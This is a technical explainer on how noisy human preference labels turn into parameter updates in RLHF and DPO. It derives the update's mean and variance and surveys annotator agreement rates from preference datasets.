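# Random preference labels and the variance of policy updates in reinforcement learning from human feedback

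## How does a human preference become a change in a model's parameters?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and training then shifts the model towards answers like the one picked. This is useful because most people can say which of two summaries they prefer, while few could write the ideal summary and nobody has a formula for it. But the picks aren't fully predictable, because people differ and the same person may choose differently tomorrow. The same two answers can therefore lead to quite different changes in the model's parameters, and how different depends on exactly how training turns a pick into a change.

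### Some vocabulary

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Given a prompt $x$, it generates a response $y$ by drawing one token after another from these probabilities. The policy, written $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, assigns a probability to each response given the prompt. The parameters $\theta$ are the numbers, often billions of them, that training changes.

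The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is very small. For example, a response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $8\times10^{-31}$. Practitioners therefore work with the log-probability, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities and is about −69 in this example.

The gradient of a quantity, written $\nabla$, lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the quantity rises as that parameter rises. Moving the parameters a short way along the gradient increases the quantity. Moving them against the gradient of a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the data, reduces the loss. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the move.

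The expectation of a random quantity is its long-run average, and the variance is the average squared distance from that average. A guaranteed pound and a coin toss for two pounds or nothing both have an expectation of one pound, but only the coin toss has any variance.

### Through a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples. The fine-tuned model then generates pairs of responses, and people choose between them. The developers fit a reward model to these choices. This is a second network that scores each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ with a single number, $r(x,y)$.

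Turning choices into numbers takes an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden reward and sets the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With a reward difference of 0, preferences split evenly. With a difference of 1, 73% prefer the first response, and with a difference of 2, 88% do. Adding the same constant to both rewards does not change these percentages. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, which is done by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the data, where $y_w$ is the winner and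 $y_l$ the loser.

Then comes the reinforcement learning proper. The policy should write responses with high reward without straying far from the fine-tuned model it began as, which now serves as a frozen reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the expectation over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes it. Without this penalty, the policy could drift toward strange text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or produce only a handful of high-scoring answers.

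Tokens are sampled discretely, so the reward cannot be differentiated through the sampled text. Policy-gradient algorithms, most commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), avoid the need for this derivative. They sample responses, score them, and move the parameters along the gradient of each response's log-probability, by an amount that depends on the score. With this method, human labels affect the policy only through the reward model, which is trained on them and then scores large numbers of responses that no person has compared.

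The Bradley-Terry model restricts the preferences it can represent. If 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the model requires 84.5% to prefer A to C, because the log-odds have to add up. If only 60% prefer A to C, the preferences still rank A above B above C, but no set of rewards fits all three percentages. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this failure with sums of log-odds around triangles of responses, and show that a bigger network doesn't fix it. The model doesn't restrict a single pair taken alone, because any probability strictly between 0 and 1 is $\sigma$ of some difference in rewards. Algebra about a single comparison therefore holds even where Bradley-Terry is false.

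### Directly, with DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, skips both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It starts from the same objective and solves it on paper. Write the KL term out and divide by $-\beta$, and the maximisation becomes

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\big(e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

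Inside the second logarithm stands the reference policy with each response's probability scaled according to its reward. These scaled numbers don't sum to one, so divide them by their total, $Z(x)$; that only adds a term that no choice of policy can change. What remains is a KL divergence between $\pi$ and the rescaled reference, and it reaches its minimum of zero when the two are identical. The best policy is therefore

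$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

As a recipe this is useless, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response anyone could write. But take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\big[\log Z(x)+\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference $Z(x)$ cancels. Put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, drop the $Z(x)$ term, and call what is left the implied reward:

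$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The reward-model loss then turns into a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

DPO takes about four lines of code. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF that Olmo 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, both from late 2025, still used DPO somewhere in their recipes. He thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineers to use a method with higher peak performance. One commonly proposed reason for DPO's lower peak, which Lambert discusses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that it learns from a fixed set of old responses, often written by other models, while a policy-gradient run keeps generating new ones. DPO is also useful for studying label noise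 because the label appears directly in the policy's loss, so its effect on the parameters can be written in one line.

### The update for one labelled pair

The winner-and-loser notation has no separate symbol for the label. If a person's choice is reversed, the two texts swap the names $y_w$ and $y_l$, and the formula looks the same. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) avoids this by ordering each pair with a rule that ignores the label, for instance by hashing the two texts, and recording the choice separately. The notation below uses such an order and calls the responses $y_1$ and $y_2$.

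| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $z$ | preference label | the recorded outcome of one comparison: 1 if the first response won, 0 if the second did |
| $p$ | label probability | the chance that a label drawn for this pair is 1, before any recording error |
| $\varepsilon$ | flip rate | the chance that a label goes into the record the wrong way round |
| $q$ | observed label probability | the chance that the recorded label is 1: $q=p(1-\varepsilon)+(1-p)\varepsilon$ |
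| $u$ | margin | the trained model's implied reward difference; in DPO, $\beta$ times the difference of the two log-ratios $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
| $s$ | model probability | the preference probability that the margin implies, $s=\sigma(u)$ |
| $d$ | direction vector | $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)$ |

The probability $p$ describes people's judgments, and $\varepsilon$ describes errors in recording them. A recorded 1 is either a label of 1 that was kept or a label of 0 that was flipped, so $q$ is the sum of the probabilities of these two cases. If $p=0.7$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, then $q=0.63+0.03=0.66$. Perfect recording with $p=0.66$ gives the same $q$, so we can't tell from a recorded label whether its randomness came from the judgment or the recording.

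*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses a single flip rate for both directions. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) allows a different rate for each direction, which is more realistic but complicates the algebra. Plain DPO has no $\varepsilon$ in its loss and, as Luo and colleagues point out, treats every reported comparison as correct.

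The model probability $s$ is the probability, implied by the policy, that the label favors the first response, not the probability that the model writes that response. If $s$ is above one half, training has raised the first response's probability relative to the second's, compared with the reference model, but the model may still be far more likely to write the second.

Now the derivation. For a pair in fixed order the DPO loss is

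$$\ell=-z\log s-(1-z)\log(1-s).$$

With $z=1$ only $-\log\sigma(u)$ is left. With $z=0$ what is left is $-\log(1-\sigma(u))=-\log\sigma(-u)$, the same loss with the responses exchanged. The derivative of $\log\sigma(u)$ with respect to $u$ is $1-s$, and that of $\log(1-\sigma(u))$ is $-s$, so

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u}=-z(1-s)+(1-z)s=s-z.$$

The margin depends on the parameters only through $\pi_\theta$, because the reference is frozen, so $\nabla u=\beta d$. By the chain rule $\nabla\ell=\beta(s-z)\,d$, and a step of gradient descent changes the parameters by

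$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\nabla\ell=\eta\,\beta(z-s)\,d.$$

The signed update coefficient $\beta(z-s)$ is $\beta$ times the forecast error, which is the outcome $z$ minus the prediction $s$, and $d$ is the direction in which that error moves the parameters. Real runs build on this single step by averaging over many pairs and usually passing the result through an optimiser that rescales it. The algebra also works when $z$ is not exactly 0 or 1. Conservative DPO, for example, replaces the binary label with a soft label, an estimate of $p$ between 0 and 1. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) lists the factor, in the present notation, as $1-s$ for ordinary DPO and as the soft label minus $s$ for conservative DPO.

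If the first response is always the winner, then $z=1$ throughout and the coefficient is $\beta(1-s)$. The update is then the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues give in their main text. It raises the log-probability of the preferred response, lowers that of the other, and weights the pair by $\sigma(-u)=1-s$, which is large when the model ranked the pair wrongly. (Their appendix swaps the two responses inside $\sigma$, but the main text is correct.) When $z=0$, the coefficient is $-\beta s$, so the same rule applies with $y_2$ as the winner and $s$ as the measure of how wrong the model was.

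The label determines whether a step raises or lowers the margin, but the two responses' own log-probabilities need not move in the matching directions. Write $g_1$ and $g_2$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, so that $d=g_1-g_2$. To first order, a step with $z=1$ changes the margin by $\eta\beta^2(1-s)\|d\|^2$, which is positive whenever $d$ isn't zero. The same step changes the winner's log-probability by $\eta\beta(1-s)(\|g_1\|^2-g_1\cdot g_2)$. For two similar texts, $g_1\cdot g_2$ can exceed $\|g_1\|^2$, and then the winner becomes less likely while the loser's log-probability falls further. Lambert shows a DPO run on a small Olmo model in which the margin widens while the chosen response's log-probability drifts down.

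### When the label could have gone the other way

The update looks deterministic in a finished dataset because each label is already recorded, but it is random before the person chooses. At that point the prompt, the two responses, the model, $\beta$ and the learning rate $\eta$ are fixed, and they determine $s$ and $d$. Only the label $z$ is unknown, so the update has two possible values, $\eta\beta(1-s)\,d$ and $-\eta\beta s\,d$. Since $s$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, these values point in opposite directions along the same line. The distance between them is $\eta\beta\|d\|$ whatever the model currently predicts.

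Suppose a prompt asks for a one-sentence summary of an email about a postponed meeting. The first response gives the new time in nine words, and the second is longer and adds the reason for the change. Let $s=0.5$. DPO normally starts with the policy equal to the reference, so every log-ratio and margin is zero, and every pair has $s=0.5$ at the first step. The loss is $\log 2\approx0.69$ with either label, a value that *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) treats as the baseline of random choice.

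With $\beta=0.1$, a label of 1 gives a coefficient of +0.05 and moves the parameters towards the terse summary, while a label of 0 gives −0.05 and moves them exactly as far towards the longer one. If two people judge the pair in turn and disagree, the second step takes the parameters almost back to where they began. Later in training, the two possible steps differ in size. At $s=0.9$, the coefficient is +0.01 for the label the model predicts and −0.09 for the other, so the other label moves the parameters nine times as far, whether the person chose it deliberately or clicked it by mistake.

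Neither $p$ nor $\varepsilon$ appears in the update. At $s=0.5$, the coefficient has size $\beta/2$ whether people all agree on a pair or split evenly. The probabilities determine only how often each step occurs. With $p=0.7$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the step towards the terse summary has probability 0.66, and the step away from it has probability 0.34.

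## How random are human preference labels?

The label probability of 0.7 and the flip rate of 0.1 in the summary example were invented. Measured values are scarce because much preference data holds only one label per pair. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists one annotator per prompt for both HH, Anthropic's set of about 169,000 comparisons, and PRISM, a dataset built around varied opinions. A single label of 1 doesn't show whether everybody would agree on the pair or the label was as random as a coin toss, which would also give a 1 half the time.

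### Why the same pair can get different labels

The same person may pick the terse email summary on Monday and the longer one on Thursday, having learned nothing in between. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In PRISM, where people score responses, they found an annotator who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 such cases, all chosen because the scores differed by at least 15 points, and classed 25 as answers with no preference behind them. Because of how they were chosen, these cases illustrate inconsistency but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

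People also have different preferences, and these differences may be quite stable. Someone reading on a phone may want a nine-word message, while the person who has to rebook the room wants the reason for the change. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sampled disagreements from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and sorted them by cause. Length was the most common cause, at 38% and 44% of the sampled cases respectively, and they conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. That is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the texts. Annotators may split over two responses of different lengths because they want different lengths, or because none of them cares much about length and each picks almost at random.

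Near-equal responses also produce randomness. If two summaries are about equally good, even a careful reader with fixed tastes has little to go on, and a trivial detail decides the choice. Finally, the label can be recorded wrongly because a labeller misclicks or confuses A with B, or because a script swaps two columns. Careless reading is a borderline case. One PRISM annotator scored a response that merely repeated the prompt 47 on one occasion and 1 on another, which Ghafouri and colleagues attribute to careless reading.

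A recorded label has two possible values, so a single probability, $q$, determines its distribution. Suppose the terse summary is recorded as preferred with probability $q=0.66$. Everyone might waver and pick it 66% of the time, 66% of people might always pick it while the rest never do, or everyone might prefer it but 34% of the labels are recorded incorrectly. If a thousand people each labelled the pair once, about 660 labels would favour the terse summary in all three cases, so the labels couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

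Asking the same people again helps. Let person $j$ choose the first response with probability $p_j$, so that $p$ is the average of $p_j$ over everyone who might label the pair, and ignore recording errors for the moment. If a person's two answers are independent given $p_j$, the chance that they match, averaged over people, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^2+(1-p_j)^2\big]=p^2+(1-p)^2+2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_j).$$

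Suppose person $j$ prefers response A to response B with probability $p_j$, and the average of $p_j$ across people is $p$. Two different people agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. The average rate at which people agree with themselves when asked again is higher by twice the variance of $p_j$, which measures how much people's stable preferences differ. If everyone chooses A with probability 0.66, both rates are 55%. If 66% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B, people always agree with themselves, but two different people still agree only 55% of the time.

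Random recording errors lower both rates, so they look like wavering. Detecting these errors requires showing labellers their recorded choice and asking whether they meant it.

### Three models of the noise

Bradley-Terry sampling puts all the randomness into the choice and none into the recording:

$$q=p=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\tau}\right).$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply people respond to a difference in reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a version of the model for robot control. At a reward difference of 1, raising $\tau$ from 1 to 2 lowers the share of people who prefer the first response from 73% to 62%. This model handles near-equal responses well, but it doesn't account for misclicks, because it makes a wrong label practically impossible when the difference in reward is large enough.

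A constant flip rate adds errors that strike every pair equally often. Rearranging the earlier formula for $q$ shows what they do:

$$q=\tfrac12+(1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

Flips pull the probability towards one half. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the probability for a unanimous pair drops from 1 to 0.9. The more popular response stays ahead as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. No pair's $q$ can exceed $1-\varepsilon$, which gives a way to estimate $\varepsilon$. If labellers are recorded as preferring gibberish to a sensible answer 4% of the time, the flip rate is probably about 4%.

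The third model lets the flip rate depend on the pair:

$$q=p\,\big(1-\varepsilon(x,y_1,y_2)\big)+(1-p)\,\varepsilon(x,y_1,y_2).$$

Labeling errors might be rare on email summaries and common on long proofs. Where the error rate exceeds one half, most labels are wrong, and collecting more of them only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Noise that varies by task can therefore do damage that evenly spread flips don't.

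The drawback of this realism is that the model can fit almost any data. Solving for the flip rate gives $\varepsilon=(p-q)/(2p-1)$, so $q=0.66$ is consistent with $p=0.9$ and 30% flips, with $p=1$ and 34% flips, and with the values in the summary example.

There is some evidence that real errors aren't evenly spread. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful, on a scale of 100, than the more consistent half. Filtering out the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were symmetric noise around a shared opinion, the two halves should have had roughly the same average. (It's also possible that the two halves simply hold different views about harm.)

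### One probability, several targets

What the model should learn depends on which explanation is correct. Given many labels for the terse summary and freedom to fit them, plain DPO converges to $s=q=0.66$, a margin of $\log(0.66/0.34)\approx0.66$. That target is correct if everyone prefers the terse summary with probability 0.66 and the labels are recorded correctly. If the true probability is 0.7 and a tenth of the labels were flipped, the margin should be 0.85. If everyone always prefers the terse summary and a third of the labels are wrong, no finite margin is large enough.

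The problem is different when annotators fall into two fixed camps, one that wants $s$ near 1 and one that wants it near 0. A value of 0.66 suits neither camp and is only a compromise for a model that can't tell its users apart. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest personalisation when people's values differ, and a better question when annotators have understood "helpful" differently. These two cases are hard to distinguish, because a person who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass any test of consistency. Averaging votes or training on soft labels gives a better estimate of $q$, but neither makes $q$ the right target.

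### From agreement to probability

Studies usually publish an agreement rate. If two labellers are drawn independently from the same pool and neither may declare a tie, they agree on a pair when both choose the first response or both choose the second:

$$A=p^2+(1-p)^2,\qquad p=\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

The second formula gives the probability of the more popular response. If all pairs had the same $p$, an agreement rate of 72% would mean $p\approx0.83$. If the data contain recording errors, the formula gives $q$ instead. The lowest possible agreement rate is 50%, which occurs when $p=0.5$, so 72% is only 22 percentage points above the minimum.

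Real pairs don't all have the same $p$, and average agreement doesn't show how much $p$ varies. Agreement of 72% could also come from a dataset in which 44% of pairs are unanimous and the other 56% are coin tosses, since $0.44+0.56\times0.5=0.72$. Two labels per pair can't distinguish this mixed dataset from a uniform one, in which every pair has the same $p$. Four labels start to distinguish them, because votes split two against two on 12% of pairs in the uniform dataset and 21% in the mixed one.

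The difference also affects how accurate a reward model can be. The best possible predictor always picks the more popular response, which would match a single labeller 83% of the time in the uniform dataset and 72% of the time in the mixed one. The limit for any other mixture with the same agreement rate lies between these two, so a reward model with 72% accuracy might already be at its limit or might be as much as 11 percentage points below it.

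### What people actually do

Early RLHF papers found agreement rates of roughly 60 to 75%. In the InstructGPT paper (Ouyang et al., 2022), the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In earlier work on summarisation (Stiennon et al., 2020), researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. At Anthropic, Bai et al. (2022) found that researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. This last figure compares two groups whose probabilities $a$ and $b$ may differ, so the agreement rate is $ab+(1-a)(1-b)$, which isn't enough to determine both $a$ and $b$.

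Newer studies use quite different designs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, has experts in an occupation compare a model's work with a human professional's. *TaP* (2025) tests a method for generating preference data and checks its labels against people's. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recruited specialists for subjects such as programming and science.

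| Data | Labellers | Labels per pair | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | ten participants, repeating their own judgements | 2, three days apart | 68.0% on 75 pairs |
| *GDPval* | experts in the occupation | at least 2 | 70.8%; a tie against a win counts half |
| *TaP* | human annotators | at least 2 | nearly 80% on 300 pairs, ties allowed |
| MultiPref, in *Diverging Preferences* | human annotators | 4 | weighted κ of 0.268 |
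| HelpSteer2 with all its annotations, in *Diverging Preferences* | human annotators | 3 to 5 | weighted κ of 0.389 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, after filtering | specialists and generalists | 3 to 5, of which 3 kept | weighted κ of 0.890 |

The repeated judgements are the most interesting row because differences between people's values can't explain the mismatches. People chose the same side in 51 of 75 cases. If the other 24 were all reversals, and all the pairs were alike, each person would have a $p_j$ of 0.8 for their favourite. The true figure is probably a bit higher, since participants could also answer "about the same", and a move from a preference to a tie counts as a mismatch. Nobody else judged these personal pairs, so the study can't show whether people agree with themselves more often than with each other on them.

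People who first called one answer "much better" kept the same preference 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". The team therefore used only the "much better" pairs for its reward model. I would expect a difference in this direction if the answers in "slightly better" pairs are nearly equal, but the two groups contain only 46 and 29 comparisons, and the 15-point gap has a standard error of about 11 points. Discarding every slight preference on this evidence seems hasty to me.

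*GDPval* supports the same conclusion. Its experts agreed most about the work of weaker models, which is easier to tell from a professional's. When other experts re-rated tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred the model's work in 23% of their ratings.

The last three rows use Cohen's κ, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and can't be converted to $p$ with the formula above. The weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The high value in the bottom row isn't evidence that specialists think alike, because Wang and colleagues kept the three annotations per pair that agreed best and removed pairs on which even those three were far apart. If five annotators chose between two responses by tossing coins, keeping the best three would still produce perfect agreement, because any five binary votes contain three that match. Wang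 and colleagues used a six-grade scale, so the effect is weaker but still present. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), quality control that discarded about half of all annotations raised κ for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706. Some of the discarded annotations were surely careless, but others may have been honest minority views, and the higher κ doesn't show which.

More labels per pair would help, although fewer than ten give little precision. Even with ten independent votes, the vote share has a standard error of 0.14 at $p=0.7$. Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected labels from at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts, which is unusual. The method in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needs vote shares as training data, and in one of the paper's four datasets the votes come from reward models instead of people.

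### When most labels contradict the reward

Robot control tasks often have a reference reward, a formula that scores what the robot does, so researchers can check human labels against it. Yang and colleagues did this for two datasets from a simulated task in which a robot hand manipulates a pen. The labels contradicted the reward in 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 55% in the other. Yang and colleagues call the annotations exceptionally noisy and say that label quality is the main factor limiting their method on these tasks.

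The 60% flip rate is higher than noise alone should produce. People who paid no attention would contradict the reward about half the time, as would people choosing between clips that were almost equally good, so either group would exceed 50% only by chance. Chance matters less with more labels. With 100 independent labels, 60% would be two standard errors above 50%, and 55% would be one. If the true flip rate is 60%, reversing every label would improve the dataset.

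A swapped column could do that, and so could people judging something other than the reward. The reward is a formula somebody designed, and Yang and colleagues open their paper by explaining how hard it is to write one that captures a task faithfully. A person comparing short clips may prefer one with a smooth movement, or with a hand that seems about to succeed, over one that has collected more points. That label contradicts the formula but still reflects what the person wanted.

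Their follow-up experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right. They randomly flipped synthetic labels in a different task, with a simulated four-legged robot, and performance fell as the flip rate neared 50%. This shows how random flips affect training, but not whether the human labels were random. The scores on the pen tasks don't help much either. Their method reached 70.2 and 89.0, which seems good for training on mostly wrong labels, but the training also included a term for imitating recorded behaviour, which may explain much of the performance. Having several people label the same clips would give better evidence. If they mostly agreed with one another and disagreed with the formula, there would be reason to question the formula.

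## What are the mean and variance of a single update?

The label probability of a pair may be hard to measure, as it was for the robot clips, but given a value for it, a few lines of algebra give the average update and the spread around it. As before, only the label varies. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) uses the same setup and treats the recorded preference as a Bernoulli draw, or biased coin toss. There the randomness comes from which person answers, but the algebra is the same if one person's answer varies.

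### The average and the spread around it

Leave out the learning rate, so that the update is $v=\beta(z-s)\,d$. (To put it back, multiply means by $\eta$ and variances by $\eta^2$.) The label's average is $p$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[v]=\beta(p-s)\,d.$$

Because $z$ is always 0 or 1, $z^2=z$, and the variance of the label is $\mathbb{E}[z^2]-\mathbb{E}[z]^2=p-p^2=p(1-p)$. The update differs from its own average by $\beta(z-p)\,d$, in which $s$ no longer appears. Hence

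$$\mathrm{Cov}(v)=\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z-p)^2\big]\,dd^\top=\beta^2p(1-p)\,dd^\top.$$

The matrix $dd^\top$ holds the product of every two entries of $d$. When it is scaled by $\beta^2p(1-p)$, its diagonal gives the variance of each parameter's change, and the other entries show which parameters move together. For a model with a billion parameters, the matrix has $10^{18}$ entries, but $d$ and the scaling factor determine all of them because the label can only move the update along one line. The total variance is the sum of the scaled diagonal, $\beta^2p(1-p)\|d\|^2$. The label adds no variance in directions perpendicular to $d$.

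The variance doesn't depend on the model probability $s$ because changing $s$ shifts both possible updates by the same amount, which changes their average but not the gap between them. For the email summaries, with $\beta=0.1$ and $p=0.7$, the average coefficient is +0.02 at $s=0.5$ and −0.02 at $s=0.9$. The standard deviation is 0.046 in both cases. At $s=0.9$, the average update reduces the margin even though seven labels in ten favour the terse summary, because the model is overconfident in that preference.

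*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves a result similar to the formula for the mean. A step of gradient descent raises a response's probability if its true chance of winning exceeds the chance implied by the model, and lowers it if the true chance is smaller. Both chances are averages over the responses it is compared with in the data. If the model rates a response too low against one alternative and equally too high against another, the errors cancel and its probability doesn't change. The theorem in effect gives each response its own parameters, whereas responses share parameters in real language models. When Kim and colleagues took a step on a single pair, a text similar to the winner also became more likely.

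Recording errors replace $p$ with $q$ in both formulas. Their effect on the variance is

$$q(1-q)=p(1-p)+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(1-2p)^2.$$

At $p=0.7$, flipping a tenth of the labels raises the variance only from 0.21 to 0.224. The mean changes more, falling from $0.2\beta$ to $0.16\beta$ at $s=0.5$. If people split evenly on a pair, flips add no variance, because the label is already as random as it can be. If people are unanimous, all the variance comes from flips and equals $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)=0.09$.

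The variance of the update can be very different from the variance of the loss. The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(u)$ with one label and $-\log\sigma(-u)$ with the other. These differ by $|u|$, so the loss has variance $p(1-p)u^2$. At the first step $u=0$, so the loss has no variance, but the update has the same variance as at any other margin. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate the variance of the loss for a noise-corrected version of DPO. With the true winner fixed, they get $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ times the squared difference between the losses for the two orders. That difference is again $|u|$ in size, so their result doesn't measure how far a flipped label moves the parameters.

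### The length of the update

Training logs usually record the length of the gradient and not its direction. For a single pair, the length of the update is $\beta\|d\|(1-s)$ with probability $p$ and $\beta\|d\|s$ with probability $1-p$. Its mean and variance are

$$\mathbb{E}\|v\|=\beta\|d\|\big[p(1-s)+(1-p)s\big],\qquad \mathrm{Var}\|v\|=\beta^2\|d\|^2p(1-p)(1-2s)^2.$$

Here the model probability does affect the variance. At $s=0.5$ both possible lengths are $\beta\|d\|/2$, so the length has no variance and only the sign of the update is random. The logged gradient length can therefore be constant even when people choose labels by tossing a coin.

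The average length is also different from the length of the average update, which is $\beta\|d\||p-s|$. If $p=s=0.5$, the average length is $\beta\|d\|/2$ but the average update is zero, because opposite updates cancel and lengths don't. The average squared length combines the mean and the variance:

$$\mathbb{E}\|v\|^2=\beta^2\|d\|^2\big[(p-s)^2+p(1-p)\big].$$

The bracket is the expected value of $(z-s)^2$, which weather forecasters call the Brier score. A better forecast can reduce the first term to zero but can't change the second.

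The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the update coefficient in units of $\beta$, and the mean length in units of $\beta\|d\|$.

| $p$ | $s$ | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean length | Mean ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.458 | 0.500 | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.218 | 0.500 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | infinite |
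| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.458 | 0.420 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.218 | 0.095 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 (a limit) | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

At $s=0.5$, where DPO normally starts, the update from a pair with $p=0.7$ has a standard deviation more than twice its mean. The mean exceeds the standard deviation only when $p$ is above about 0.854. At that value of $p$, two independent labellers agree 75% of the time, which is at the top of the range that the early RLHF papers reported.

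Agreement rates are more useful for estimating label variance than for estimating $p$. Two labellers disagree on a pair with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the label variance is half the disagreement rate. Because this relation is linear, it also holds for averages over a dataset, however much $p$ varies from pair to pair. With 72% agreement, the average label variance is 0.14, whether every pair has $p\approx0.83$ or some pairs always get the same label and the rest have $p=0.5$. Two labels per pair are enough to estimate this average, although they give little information about any particular pair.

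The InstructGPT labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, which gives an average label variance of 0.137, including recording errors. At the first step, every label produces a squared coefficient of $0.25\beta^2$. Label noise makes up about 55% of that, and the average update makes up the other 45%. If the labellers agreed 60% of the time, noise would make up 80%.

### Why the noise outlasts the average update

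DPO's average loss on a pair is lowest where $s=p$, as Qu and colleagues also derive. The average update is zero there, but the labels are as random as before. At $s=p=0.7$, 70% of labels set the coefficient to $+0.3\beta$ and the other 30% set it to $-0.7\beta$. These average to zero, since $0.7\times0.3=0.3\times0.7$, but their standard deviation is still $0.458\beta$, the same as at the first step. Each new label therefore still moves the model even though it has already learned $p$, and only a small learning rate or averaging over a batch limits how far.

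At $s=p=0.95$ the two possible coefficients differ more in size. On average, nineteen labels in twenty produce a coefficient of $+0.05\beta$, and the twentieth produces $-0.95\beta$, which is nineteen times as large in magnitude. An almost perfect model therefore takes mostly small steps and occasionally a large one, with an average length of 0.095 and a standard deviation of 0.196.

A correct soft label would stop the movement, because conservative DPO's coefficient is zero when the soft label and $s$ both equal $p$. With a binary label, the coefficient is never zero at a finite margin, because $s$ is strictly between 0 and 1.

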